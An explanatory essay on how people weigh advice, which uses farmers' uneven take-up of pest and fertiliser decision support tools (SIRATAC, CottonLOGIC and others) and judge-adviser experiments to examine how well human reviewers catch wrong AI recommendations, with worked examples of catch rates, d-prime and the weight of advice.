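# Why advice is ignored or trusted too much, and what this means for human review of AI recommendations

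## Two ways to misuse advice, and how to tell them apart

*Decision Support Systems adoption in pesticide management* (Akaka, García-Gallego and colleagues, 2024) reports that European farmers make little use of software that advises them on pests and crop diseases, although it cites an estimate that such software can halve fungicide spraying. In 2026, a farmer in Chuzhou, China, killed about 25 acres of sesame seedlings by following a chatbot's herbicide advice (TechRadar, *Farmer ends up killing 25 acres of his crops after trusting AI*, 2026).

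Anyone can avoid wasting good advice by accepting everything, or avoid following bad advice by rejecting everything, but avoiding both mistakes at once is hard. This matters beyond farming because organisations that use artificial intelligence in a decision often leave the final choice to a person so that humans stay in control. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes this practice and cites many experiments in which people working with an AI system did worse than the system would have done alone.

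### Tools, advisers and reviewers

A decision support tool is software or a paper guide that turns data about a case into a recommendation or forecast. *IPM Decisions Platform* (Ramsden, Nordskog and colleagues, 2025) describes a free European website that gathers such tools for pest management. For a Danish tool covering wheat and barley diseases, the farmer enters the crop variety's susceptibility, the percentage of plants showing infection and the crop's growth stage, and the tool returns a risk forecast with some guidance. Another tool predicts when carrot flies will emerge and lay eggs, so that growers know when to look for them.

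The second tool leaves the grower to work out what to do, and many systems that researchers present as decision support do the same. *From Prediction to Practice* (Shadjou, Mohsenian et al., 2026) reviewed 165 studies that applied AI to the sustainability of livestock farming. Only 26 identified a specific decision and used the model to compare options or recommend an action. This matters for what follows because a person given only a forecast can believe or doubt it but has no recommendation to accept or reject.

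An adviser is a person or system that recommends an action to someone else, who makes the decision. A farm adviser is usually an agronomist who visits the farm or takes the farmer's calls, and who may also use decision support tools. An AI recommendation is advice from a machine, such as a chatbot's spraying plan or a score that rates a defendant as likely to reoffend.

Human oversight covers any arrangement in which people monitor an AI system and can correct or stop it. One form is case-by-case review, in which a reviewer can accept, change or reject each recommendation before it takes effect. Oversight depends partly on the reviewer's ability. *Beyond accuracy: what AI assurance needs to establish in public services* (2026) points out that it also depends on which outputs reach the reviewer. Even a perfect reviewer cannot catch an error that the system never sends for review.

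### Four outcomes

A recommendation is right or wrong, and the person who receives it accepts or rejects it. That gives four outcomes.

| | Recommendation is right | Recommendation is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person accepts it** | Good advice used | Over-reliance |
| **Person rejects it** | Under-reliance | Error caught |

Over-reliance is accepting a wrong recommendation, and under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring a right one. Appropriate reliance means telling right recommendations from wrong ones and acting accordingly. It has to be judged over many cases rather than from a single good outcome, because someone who accepts every recommendation will also accept the right ones.

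Two rates summarise the pattern. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that a reviewer rejects, and the false rejection rate is the share of right ones that the reviewer rejects. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and two reviewers each reject 100. The first reads the cases and rejects 80 wrong recommendations and 20 right ones. The second picks 100 at random, on average 10 wrong ones and 90 right ones.

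| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 80 | 10 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 20 | 90 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 20 | 90 |
| Right recommendations accepted | 880 | 810 |
| Acceptance rate | 90% | 90% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 10% |
| False rejection rate | 2.2% | 10% |
| Share of accepted recommendations that are wrong | 2.2% | 10% |

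Without any review, 10% of the recommendations that took effect would be wrong. The random reviewer rejects 90 good recommendations, and 10% of the accepted ones are still wrong. An auditor who looked only at the acceptance rate could not tell these two people apart.

The algebra shows why. If *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, then

rejection rate = *e* × catch rate + (1 − *e*) × false rejection rate.

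When *e* is 10%, a reviewer who rejects 10% of the advice could be catching every error and rejecting nothing else, but could equally be catching no errors and rejecting 11% of the good advice. Outside an experiment, the auditor seldom knows *e* either. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes a more extreme case, in which an AI system is right 66.7% of the time on a question with two possible answers and people follow it 66.7% of the time. Their final answers could be anywhere from 33.3% to 100% correct, depending on which recommendations they overturn.

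A high rejection rate is no more reassuring than a low one. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns against treating frequent corrections as evidence of good oversight, and calls for also examining the reasons for rejections, the time reviewers spend, and individual cases in qualitative detail. Even rejecting a high share of errors proves little on its own. *Beyond Accuracy: How Procedural Traces Shift the Decision Criterion of LLM Overseers* (2026), which reports an experiment with AI models as overseers, gives the example of an overseer that rejects 99% of errors but is mostly just suspicious, since it also rejects 58% of correct recommendations. The experiment therefore also recorded whether the overseer, when it rejected an error, named the requirement that the recommendation had broken.

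Signal detection theory, which the same experiment used, is a standard method in psychology for separating suspicion from discernment. It converts each rate into a position on the normal curve, written *z*, and takes the difference: *d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false rejection rate). A reviewer who cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones scores zero, however often they reject. The random reviewer above therefore scores zero, and the careful one scores about 2.9. Whether review is worth having also depends on, among other things, what the reviewer puts in place of a rejected recommendation and how much harm each kind of error does.

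### Trust, reliance and how studies measure them

Trust is an attitude, the belief that an adviser will help when the outcome is uncertain, whereas reliance is an act that others can observe. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed how experiments measure the two and found that researchers often blur them. Either can occur without the other. A caseworker who doubts a risk score may follow it anyway because departing from it requires a written justification, and a farmer who thinks highly of an app may never open it. So researchers can't tell from a questionnaire showing high trust in an AI system whether people accept its mistakes.

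Most experiments measure reliance by asking participants the same question twice, once before they see the advice and once after. Researchers count how often people switch to the advice or, where the answer is a number, measure how far they move towards it; *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes both measures. Researchers need the first answer because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, nobody can infer reliance when the person's own answer already matched the advice. Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI recommendation given that it differs from their own.

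This creates a gap between the psychology and the practical question. Someone who independently makes the same mistake as the AI system has not relied on it in the psychologist's sense, yet the wrong recommendation still goes through. The catch rate counts that case as a failure, and for the patient or the loan applicant it is one. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis examined, 10 judged people by their final decisions, which includes such cases, and another 10 looked only at cases of initial disagreement. (The remaining two asked whether the technology's influence on people did good or harm.)

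The experiments that start from disagreement usually report two figures. One is the share of cases in which the person was wrong, the advice was right and the person switched. The other is the share in which the person was right, the advice was wrong and the person held firm. The pair is sensible, but researchers have not agreed on how to calculate it. For example, an AI system might be wrong in 20 of 100 disagreements, and the person might give way in 10 of those 20. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) divides the 10 by the 20 cases of wrong advice, which puts over-reliance at 50%. The formula that Raees and Papangelis list divides the 10 by all 100 disagreements, which gives 10%. Over-reliance percentages from different papers therefore can't be safely compared without checking what each one divides by.

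Guo and colleagues measure how much these mistakes lower people's scores. They first calculate the best score anyone could reach by choosing, case by case, between the person's own answer and the AI system's. They then calculate the best score for someone who must follow the AI system exactly as often as the real participants did, but who picks the cases perfectly. The drop from the first score to the second is the loss from relying too much or too little overall. The further drop to the participants' actual score is the loss from following the advice in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. Both reviewers in the example above accept the ideal number of recommendations, so by this measure any difference between their scores is discrimination loss.

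The distinction changes how we interpret experimental results. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had led people to over-rely on the AI system. The reanalysis found that participants did follow it more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Persuading participants to trust the AI system less overall would have improved their performance by almost nothing, whereas helping them spot its weak answers might have improved it a good deal.

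Such experiments probably don't describe reviewers at work very well. Twenty of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used lay people or crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, and seven used a simulated AI system. Most measured one-off encounters, so they cannot show how a reviewer behaves after months with the same system. The two-answer method also lets participants form their own view before they see the recommendation, a chance many reviewers don't get.

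### When nobody knows the right answer

All of these measures require knowing which recommendations were right, and in some tasks researchers do know. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) tested people on errors by commercial face-recognition software, where the experimenters knew whether two photographs showed the same person. Even untrained reviewers caught false matches, though they caught a smaller share when the software ran at stricter security settings, which produce fewer errors but ones that are harder to spot. A reviewer's catch rate therefore depends on the errors they are shown, and it may fall as the AI system improves.

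A farmer who sprays often never learns whether it was necessary, because he does not see what the same field would have done unsprayed. Akaka and colleagues observe that spraying when the real risk is low rarely has acute repercussions, while an unchecked infestation can cost a farmer dearly. Needless spraying is therefore much harder to notice than a failure to spray when it was needed. A lender has the reverse problem, since it is hard to notice that a loan was wrongly refused when the applicant never has the chance to repay it.

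It is also not always clear what "right" should mean. If a tool puts the risk of disease at 80% and advises spraying, and no disease comes, the advice was reasonable even though the spraying was unnecessary. Guo and colleagues object to judging reliance only by outcomes, because a person can decide well on the available evidence and be unlucky. In other cases, the answer key is itself a matter of judgment. The study of AI in public services counted an output as correct when it matched human coders' labels, and acknowledged that some of those labels may be wrong. Much of what a chatbot writes has no single correct version.

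### What carries over from farming

Farming offers decades of experience with advice that people were free to use or ignore. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025), based on interviews with 16 people in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector, separates the choice to consult a tool from the choice to follow it. A farmer who never opens the app has made only the first choice. A reviewer usually has to consider the recommendation, because it arrives with the case and the job is to respond to it. Low uptake of farm tools is therefore weak evidence about how often a reviewer would reject good advice.

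The other large difference is who bears the loss from a wrong decision. A farmer owns the crop and lives with the result, which can make refusing advice more sensible than it looks. Ramsden and colleagues list, among the reasons why farm tools have had limited impact, that some are not cautious enough for farmers who need protection against a rare but ruinous epidemic. A farmer who sprays against such a tool's advice may be knowingly insuring against one. An appointed reviewer often bears little of the loss, which falls on the applicant, the patient or the defendant. According to Yu and colleagues, reviewers instead face legal, professional or political liability and a change in workload. These pressures don't necessarily favour the correct decision. If agreeing with the system is easier to defend than overruling it, a reviewer may agree for that reason alone.

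A farmer can also learn more by walking into the field and looking at the leaves, while a reviewer may have only the file the AI system worked from, and perhaps a few minutes to read it.

Farmers taking advice and people reviewing AI recommendations make the same kind of judgment. They have some knowledge of their own, can only partly observe how reliable the source is, and must decide whether checking a recommendation is worth the trouble. Evidence from farming should therefore help explain why people consult an adviser, believe it and stop checking it. It is a much poorer guide to how often reviewers will do these things when they must respond to every case. It may still bear on the common hope that people will check carefully if they have enough at stake. The sesame grower had his own crop at stake and did not check. A single case cannot settle the matter, but it gives some reason to doubt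 schemes that rely on a reviewer's motivation when the loss will be someone else's.

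## Why farmers left decision support tools unused

Farmers did not consult a great many decision support tools, so they had no advice from them to accept or reject. *Probing the enigma of the decision support system for farmers* (2002) reports that for most of the previous 25 years, decision support software seemed certain to become a standard part of running a family farm once farmers had computers. By 2002, about 75% of Australian grain growers owned a computer and farmers could choose from hundreds of affordable packages, but use of the packages had not grown with computer ownership.

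### How good the unused advice was

Ignoring advice is a mistake only if the advice is worth following, and there is good evidence that decision support tools' advice on fungicides often was. Farmers traditionally spray on a fixed schedule, regardless of how likely disease is that week. A disease-forecasting tool predicts the risk of disease and recommends spraying when that risk exceeds a threshold. Lázaro, Makowski and Vicent (2021), in *Decision support systems halve fungicide use compared to calendar-based strategies*, pooled 80 experiments and concluded that such tools can cut fungicide treatments by at least half without compromising disease control.

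They reached this conclusion by comparing the two methods at the same number of sprays. With equal numbers of sprays, the tools kept disease down as well as the calendar did. With half as many sprays, disease became more common under both methods, but less so when a tool had chosen the dates. *Reducing the use of pesticides by 50%, an achievable goal*, the researchers' own summary, reports that the increase with a tool was no more than 5.1% over the full calendar programme. The tools therefore help growers choose which sprays to leave out. A grower who instead skipped every other date would also halve his spraying, but he would see considerably more disease.

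"Without compromising disease control" is slightly generous, since there was a little more disease, which might matter to a fruit grower whose buyers reject blemished produce. More importantly, the experiments compared spraying schedules, and researchers made sure each one was followed. A working farmer may get the recommendation when the ground is too wet for the sprayer or the contractor is busy elsewhere. He may also have less to gain, because if he already skips some calendar sprays in dry weather, a tool can't save him those treatments.

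Reported savings from services in commercial use can be much lower. *Decision support systems and resistant cultivars to significantly reduce fungicide use* (Vandermoere, Eeckhout and Vanhaverbeke, 2026) reports 11.7% fewer fungicide applications for a warning service against late blight, a potato disease. The two savings may not have the same baseline, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much of the saving is lost between a trial and a farm. It is still a reason not to promise every grower a saving of half.

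### The rise and liquidation of SIRATAC

The Australian cotton industry took up computer advice earlier and more widely than most. SIRATAC was an online pest management program for irrigated cotton, which *Heliothis* caterpillars damage badly. According to *Economic Optimisation in SIRATAC* (1990), a report for Australia's Cotton Research and Development Corporation, the program based its insect control recommendations on samples from each separately managed block of crop. Someone had to walk the block, count the insects, and enter the counts through a terminal connected to a central computer. Growers also supplied counts of flower buds and bolls, the pods that hold the cotton.

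The program then predicted what would happen to the eggs and larvae already on the plants and recommended what to do about them. It could not predict how many more eggs the moths would lay over the next few days, which a grower deciding whether to spray would also want to know.

The industry funded a company, SIRATAC Ltd, to sell the service. From 1983 the company supported itself and kept technical officers in four growing regions. *SIRATAC Database uses and Siratac Ltd. Developments*, the company's own account by Larsen, gives the area of cotton that growers managed with the program.

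| Year | Hectares |
|---|---|
| 1980 | 1,100 |
| 1981 | 7,500 |
| 1982 | 12,500 |
| 1983 | 32,100 |
| 1984 | 42,000 |
| 1985 | 48,000 |
| 1986 | 32,000 |
| 1987 | 51,000 |

By then about a quarter of the industry was using SIRATAC, and 35% had used it at some point. If the two shares are comparable, nearly three in ten of those who had tried the program had stopped using it. The industry was worried enough about this "poor adoption rate" to commission a study, CRDC's *An investigation of SIRATAC's role in the Australian Cotton Industry* (1987), which sought the views of users, former users and growers who had never tried the program. Reaching a quarter of the industry within eight years may look poor only because the sponsors had hoped nearly everyone would use it. Larsen conceded that growers with long experience might do just as well without the program, so even the company selling it did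 not think every non-user was making a mistake.

Users complained that handling and entering the data was complicated and slow. CSIRO, the Australian government research agency that was rebuilding the program, admitted this to growers in 1988. Users had to connect to the central computer, get through a tedious log-on sequence and type in commands and names line by line.

A rough calculation makes complaints like these look more reasonable. Suppose a grower consults a program ten times a season, for half an hour each time, and it leads to one better decision worth $200. He has earned $40 an hour. If his fields were ten times as large, he would have earned $400 an hour. But if he has the smaller farm and already judges pests so well that the program improves only one decision every five seasons, he earns $8 an hour and might sensibly stop using it. (Any misleading advice from the program would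 lower all of these figures.) He could reach that decision, by calculation or by feel, without doubting that the program is accurate.

SIRATAC Ltd tried to cut the time by offering a handheld terminal that people could carry into the field. CSIRO's remedy was a complete rewrite, SIRATAC Plus, with forms, buttons and graphs. It would reduce the typing that some growers disliked and let them enter data without first connecting to the central computer. But the new version would initially run only on a Macintosh, so many growers would have to buy a new computer. The speaker compared this to farmers having to give up their bullocks to get the benefits of a tractor.

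*SIRATAC-PLUS*, the report on a planned field test of cotton management software, records that the software did not arrive in usable form for the 1989/90 season, so growers never got the chance to decide whether it was worth using. CRDC's *Development of micro-computer cotton management packages* (1991) calls the project a failure and dates its abandonment to 1990. SIRATAC Ltd had already gone into liquidation in mid-1989.

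The liquidation probably didn't mean that growers had rejected the advice. The area under the program had reached its highest level only two years earlier, and after the company collapsed, some users formed a group that kept the old system running for two more seasons. The CRDC report on SIRATAC's economics describes online systems as an "evolutionary dead end" by 1988, and the industry turned to packages that ran on a grower's own computer. The same report notes that researchers had become less sure how well cotton recovers from early insect damage, which limited the ability of SIRATAC's crop model to find the most profitable strategy. Some of the growers who stayed away may therefore have been right to be cautious, whether or not they knew about these doubts.

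### Tools that take over the decision

McCown (2002) compared nine development efforts and 14 products to find a reason for disuse deeper than fixable faults such as slow software. McCown separates tools by the part they play in the farmer's thinking. Some tools work out a complete best plan, replacing the farmer's own decision process. Farmers resisted these, and McCown's most striking examples are elaborate expert systems that went unused. Farmers made more use of tools that informed a decision they were still making themselves, either by revealing something about the crop or soil that they could not easily see or by offering a powerful way to reason about it. The carrot-fly forecast described earlier seems to belong with these, because it tells growers when to look but leaves the rest to them.

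If McCown is right, making a program more complete can make farmers like it less. A designer who adds costs, weather and labour to a spraying model so that it can name the best course of action also leaves the farmer with less to decide. Some farmers resent this. *Involving Stakeholders in Agricultural Decision Support Systems*, by Rose, Parker and colleagues, quotes a Welsh hill farmer with forty years' experience who said he laughed at academics, barely out of college, who told him what to do, and it includes several similar remarks. But he objected to who was giving the advice at least as much as to losing the decision, and McCown's theory covers only the loss of the decision.

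McCown's claim is hard to test. The case histories cover tools that presumably differed in price, reliability and ease of use, as well as in whether they aided or replaced the farmer's thinking, and a tool that tries to calculate everything is likely to need more data entry too. SIRATAC also fits the claim poorly, because it told growers what to do about their insects and a quarter of the industry still used it. Growers may have treated its recommendation as one opinion among several, which would make it an aid to their thinking, but then the classification depends on the user as well as on the program. Mackrell, Kerr and von Hellens (2009), in *A qualitative case study of the adoption and use*, found something similar with CottonLOGIC, the free package that later took over parts of SIRATAC. The people who got most out of it adapted it to their changing needs, often in ways that its builders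 had not foreseen. If the same tool can replace one grower's thinking and aid another's, designers can't tell in advance which kind they have built.

McCown also points to a difference between family farms and hierarchical organisations. When a family farmer doesn't want to use a program, its developers have few ways to change his mind. A hospital or a benefits office can tell its staff to use one. Staff might still feel the resistance that McCown describes, but they would have to express it in some other way, for instance by taking the program's recommendations less seriously.

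### What farmers in England and Wales said

In *Decision support tools for agriculture*, Rose, Sutherland and colleagues (2016) surveyed farmers face to face about their use of such tools. They surveyed 244 of the 782 farmers they had been able to reach in seven areas of England and Wales, then held longer interviews in three of the areas with 45 of those surveyed and 33 advisers. With help from agricultural experts, they also identified 395 tools available to UK farmers.

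Between them, the farmers and advisers were using 73 tools. That figure is probably too low, because the survey asked each farmer to name no more than the three most useful. 49% of the farmers used some kind of tool, but this may overstate the use of software like SIRATAC, since Rose and colleagues also counted paper guidance, text alerts and accounting programs. Only 28% of farmers named software among the tools they found most useful, while 22% named paper guides and 10% named phone apps.

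From the interviews, the researchers drew fifteen factors that affect whether people use a tool, and sorted them into four groups.

| How the factors work | Factors |
|---|---|
| They directly affect whether someone intends to use the tool | Performance; ease of use; recommendation by peers; trust; cost; habit; relevance to the particular farm; whether farmer and adviser use compatible tools |
| They make the direct factors stronger or weaker | Age; size of farm; type of farm; education in computing |
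| They determine whether a willing person can use it | Practical conditions, such as phone signal, suitable devices and time in the working day |
| They push people towards a tool even if it is a poor one | Help in complying with rules; marketing |

Trust is only one item on this list, and it was not among those interviewees raised most often. When they did raise it, they often meant trust in the tool's maker. One agronomist would trust a tool from the cereal growers' levy body, would trust one from a manufacturer about "50%", and would not even pick up some products. He could judge this before seeing any recommendations. Much of the research on trust in AI looks at how people react to a system's successes and mistakes, but they can only react to these once they are willing to try the system.

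The survey results fit the rough calculation about SIRATAC fairly well. Larger farms were more likely to use a tool. A hill farmer with 200 ewes thought it wasn't worth bothering, but said he might get something if he had 2,000. Cereal farms used tools more than dairy or lowland grazing farms did. One livestock adviser explained that a sheep farmer whose flock is out on the mountain may not even know how many animals he has, so he has nothing to type in. Based on the researchers' regression, a farmer's odds of using any tool were about a third lower than those of an otherwise similar farmer ten years younger. Education and income made no clear difference to overall use, although better-educated farmers were more likely to find software useful.

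Other obstacles had nothing to do with the quality of the advice. Farmers described phone signals too weak to load anything in the field. One man who worked more or less alone said he had to be outside whenever it was light. In the follow-up paper by Rose, Parker and colleagues, an adviser recalls teaching 27 farmers to use a free package for planning nitrogen fertiliser. Most had forgotten how by the evening, and after a second session they forgot again within six hours. He gave up and built his own spreadsheet, then took it round local farms and asked farmers to try to break it. He says most farmers can learn it in ten minutes and pick it up again after three months away. However, he is describing his own product, and the paper cautions against declaring success before many people have taken it up.

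The same problems occur outside farming. For the same paper, the researchers reviewed 34 studies of decision support systems in active use, and their search covered health care, construction and manufacturing. Usability came up most often as a reason for success or failure, with 34 mentions, followed by how well the system fitted the user's task and working day, with 30. Clear benefits had 22 mentions and trust had 17.

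However, the reasons people give for not doing something may not be the real ones. Someone who has never seriously considered buying a program can still say that it costs too much. Rose and colleagues (2016) found that a large proportion of farmers who had received grants covering 80% or all of the price were not using their tools regularly. Some farmers said they would never have bought the software without a grant, but covering the price was often not enough to get farmers to use it regularly.

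The researchers single out marketing and help with compliance as particularly influential, though they do not rank the fifteen factors numerically. Interviewees did not mention marketing especially often, but this is to be expected, because farmers can't explain why they ignored a tool they have never heard of. The developers who presented their products at a workshop for the study talked mostly about performance, ease of use, trust, compliance and cost. They seldom mentioned farmers' conversations with neighbours and advisers, although many farmers had first come across tools that way.

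### Influence without use, and use without influence

So far, this section has treated low use as low influence. But the two can differ, and use itself is hard to measure, as the figures for CottonLOGIC show. *Farming systems models* (Carberry, Bange and colleagues) cites a figure of one in five Australian cotton growers and consultants actively using it to make crop decisions. *Continued development and field evaluation of micro-computer cotton management packages* (Bange and Deutscher, 2003) counts over 1,100 registered users and reports a survey of 135 people that found CottonLOGIC in use across 51% of the country's cotton area. All of these figures could be true at once, because some registered users may never open the software, and a few people who manage large areas can account for half of the hectares.

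The area figure also doesn't show how many growers took the program's advice. People used CottonLOGIC to keep records on 93% of the area where it was in use. Bange and Deutscher, who worked on the program, also report decision support on 69% of that area. But the two pest models covered 31% and 19%, and the nitrogen model 11%, so together the three covered at most 61%. The 69% therefore seems to include land where people used the program only to identify insects, a feature in use on 41% of the area. The most widely used of the three models informed decisions on less than a third of that area, or about 16% of Australia's cotton.

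Advice from decision support tools can also reach farmers who don't use computers, through their advisers. All 33 advisers whom Rose and colleagues interviewed regularly used some kind of decision support, and several said that their clients left technical decisions to them. A farmer who says in a survey that he uses no tools may be spraying on a date that his agronomist got from one.

Farmers can also stop using a tool after they have learned what they can from it. The best-known case is FARMSCAPE, a research programme that worked with grain and cotton growers in north-eastern Australia for over a decade. Its scientists used APSIM, a computer model that simulates how crops grow in a given soil and climate under different management. By design, a researcher or trained adviser ran the simulations, and farmers asked what would happen if they did things differently.

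Carberry and colleagues, who helped to develop this approach, describe some of the questions. One grower in New South Wales wanted to know how a four-year rotation of cotton, sorghum, chickpeas and wheat would perform on his land, and the model ran it through a hundred years of local weather records. A grower in Queensland thought that he had missed his chance to plant corn because his fields had stayed wet until the middle of October. The simulations, which took account of his soil moisture and the state of the climate that season, showed yields still rising with later planting until the end of the month. He changed his mind, planted, and averaged over 7.5 tonnes a hectare. (The good harvest doesn't prove the model right, since one season can't show what would have happened otherwise, but the simulation clearly changed the decision.)

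*The Cumulative Tradition of Decision Support Systems Research* (Ingram, 2022), a review of the Australian experience, reports that farmers treated the simulations as a kind of management game, trying things out and working out rules for what to do in various conditions. Once they had a rule, they needed the service less. This surprised the researchers, who had expected farmers to keep coming back for forecasts about a particular field in a particular season. Ingram also cites Long and Parton (2012) on users who stopped using tools after they had "learnt the principles". The scientists behind Yield Prophet, a later Australian tool that gave growers and agronomists access to APSIM, drew on this history. They wanted to let people explore "what if" questions rather than make the decision for them.

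McCown goes further and says that in many cases farmers could drop a tool "without loss" once they had learned from it. A farmer who has absorbed the rule would seldom get a different answer from the program, so running it is no longer worth the half hour in the earlier calculation. A survey would count him as having abandoned the tool when it had influenced him most.

This is plausible, but it is also convenient for the developers of a little-used tool to believe, and much of the evidence comes from the researchers who built the tools and from what farmers told them. *SIRATAC and CottonLOGIC* (2002), in which two cotton scientists look back on two decades of such tools, likewise finds a consensus that they influenced practice, drawing partly on anecdotes. A proper test would compare the decisions of former users with those of current users and of similar farmers who never tried the tool.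 Farmers may also be able to stop using a tool "without loss" only for a while. Rules about soil moisture probably stay accurate longer than rules about which chemical kills which insect. SIRATAC's staff recalculated each season how well the insecticides were working and updated the program, so a grower who learned its rules in 1984 and then stopped using it would have missed every later change.

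People also use some tools without much caring for their advice. Rose and colleagues (2016) were puzzled to find that farmers and advisers widely used a software package for planning fertiliser, although they complained about it bitterly. One adviser called it a beast and had not met many people who got on with it. Another sometimes felt like throwing it out of the window, but said he kept it because having it took a lot of weight off if an inspector came. British farmers must observe limits on fertiliser and keep records to prove it, and the package produced records that inspectors liked to see. The researchers concluded that this outweighed its failings. Other interviewees wondered whether compliance software in general made anyone a better farmer, but agreed that it was very good for traceability.

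The study did not examine whether the package changed how much fertiliser anyone spread. It may have, since a person who has to fill in the figures might notice that they are too high, but the package's popularity is not evidence either way. Similarly, if an office requires staff to open an AI recommendation before they close a case, the log will show that everyone opened it, whether or not they considered it.

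Chatbots reduce the effort of getting advice more than any redesign of SIRATAC could have. A farmer can ask a question in his own words and get an answer in seconds, without logging on or typing in insect counts. By the earlier calculation, advice that takes almost no time is worth seeking even if it seldom improves a decision, so people should ask more often and about more things. But the insect counts, though tedious, tied SIRATAC's recommendation to a particular block of cotton on a particular day. If a farmer asks a chatbot a one-line question about weeds and doesn't supply such details some other way, the answer will be based on very little information about his field.

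## How much weight people give to advice

A farmer who reads a recommendation can accept it, reject it, or move his decision part of the way towards it. Psychologists have spent decades measuring how far people move, usually with judge-adviser experiments, in which the "judge" is the person who makes the decision.

### The judge-adviser experiment

As in the two-answer experiments described earlier, the judge estimates a number, such as the distance between two cities, before and after seeing an adviser's estimate. The adviser may be a person, a group or an algorithm, and accurate judges sometimes earn a bonus. The weight of advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

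weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose a farmer plans to spread 180 kg of nitrogen per hectare, a tool recommends 140, and he settles on 168. The weight is (168 − 180) / (140 − 180), or 0.3. It would be zero if he ignored the tool and one if he adopted its figure. It would fall outside that range if he overshot the tool's figure or moved away from it, but *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) cites an estimate that perhaps fewer than 5% of responses do so.

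The measure can give extreme values when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the tool's advice had been 178 and the farmer had revised his estimate from 180 to 174, the weight he gave the advice would be 3. Researchers therefore often exclude cases with small gaps or cap the ratio, and these choices can affect the results.

An average weight of 0.3 can also come from different patterns of behaviour. Everyone might move 30% of the way towards the advice, or three in ten might adopt it fully while the rest ignore it. *Seeking advice* notes that people combine their own estimate with the adviser's in only some cases. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues apply a "dual hurdle" model, a statistical method for data that cluster at both ends of a scale. The distinction matters for review because someone who must approve or refuse a loan can't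 move 30% of the way. The nearest equivalent is how often they follow a recommendation they disagree with.

### Why people favour their own estimates

People usually stay closer to their own estimate than to the advice, a tendency psychologists call egocentric discounting. According to *Advice taking when the stakes are high*, a 2006 review put the typical weight at 0.2 to 0.3, while a more recent meta-analysis of more than 17,000 people found an average of 0.39. The meta-analysts thought the true figure might be lower because of publication bias. People gave a weight of 0.48 to advisers they believed were good, 0.37 to advisers they knew nothing about, and 0.32 to advisers they believed were poor. The difference between the last two was not reliable.

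One explanation is that people know their own reasons but not the adviser's. The farmer remembers the pale patch in his lower field that made him choose 180 kg, but he sees only the tool's answer, 140 kg, and none of its reasoning. If this were the whole explanation, advisers who gave reasons should have much more influence than those who didn't. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) counts against this, at least for moral dilemmas.

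Another explanation is anchoring, the tendency to start from the first number that comes to mind and adjust too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict how high-school students had ranked on a maths test. People who saw a statistical model's forecast before making their own differed from it by 8 percentiles on average, less than half the 19-percentile difference among those who never saw it. This doesn't prove that the order mattered, because no group saw the forecast after making their own. But if people do anchor on whatever comes first, the bias towards one's own estimate arises partly because experiments ask for that estimate first, and a reviewer who finds the recommendation at the top of the file may be biased towards the recommendation instead.

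Overconfidence may also contribute. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants looked at 160 photographs and estimated the probability that each person was over 21, with the help of AI recommendations. They gave the AI about 0.03 less weight for every ten points more confident they were in their own judgment (on a scale of 100), and about 0.03 more for every ten points more accurate they believed the AI to be. These differences are modest, and confidence can be justified, since someone who is good at guessing ages should give the AI less weight.

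*Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues against treating discounting as a mistake. It accepts that people in these experiments would earn more if they took more advice, but notes that trusting too readily outside the laboratory can do serious harm, because advisers there may be careless or have something to sell. A farmer who halves any figure a chemical manufacturer gives him might carry the habit into an experiment where the adviser has nothing to sell.

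### What the wrong weight costs

Suppose that the farmer's errors and the tool's errors are independent and that neither tends to be too high or too low. Write *s* for the standard deviation of the farmer's error, *t* for that of the tool's, and *w* for the weight he gives to the advice. The standard deviation of his final error is then

√[(1 − *w*)²*s*² + *w*²*t*²],

which is smallest when *w* = *s*² / (*s*² + *t*²). The table assumes that the farmer's own error has a standard deviation of 20.

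| Error of the advice | Best weight | Final error at the best weight | Final error at a weight of 0.3 | Final error if he copies the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 8.9 | 14.3 | 10 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 14.1 | 15.2 | 20 |
| 40 | 0.2 | 17.9 | 18.4 | 40 |

A fixed weight of 0.3 protects the farmer against bad advice but wastes much of the benefit of good advice. When the advice is as good as his own judgment, he loses little accuracy by using 0.3. When the tool's error is half the size of his, he gets only about half of the available improvement, and he would do better to copy the tool's answer. When the advice is poor, 0.3 is nearly ideal, and copying doubles his error.

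With the same numbers, review can do harm. Suppose an organisation has a system with an error of 10 and appoints reviewers whose own error is 20. If the reviewers give the system's output a weight of only 0.3 and their own judgement a weight of 0.7, the error rises from 10 to 14.3.

The farmer's and the tool's errors may well not be independent. If both rely on the same faulty soil test, they will tend to be wrong in the same direction. When their errors are equally large and have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the advice is still 0.5, but the final error falls only to 17.3, compared with 17.8 at a weight of 0.3. The advice improves accuracy less than it would if the errors were independent, so discounting it also loses less accuracy.

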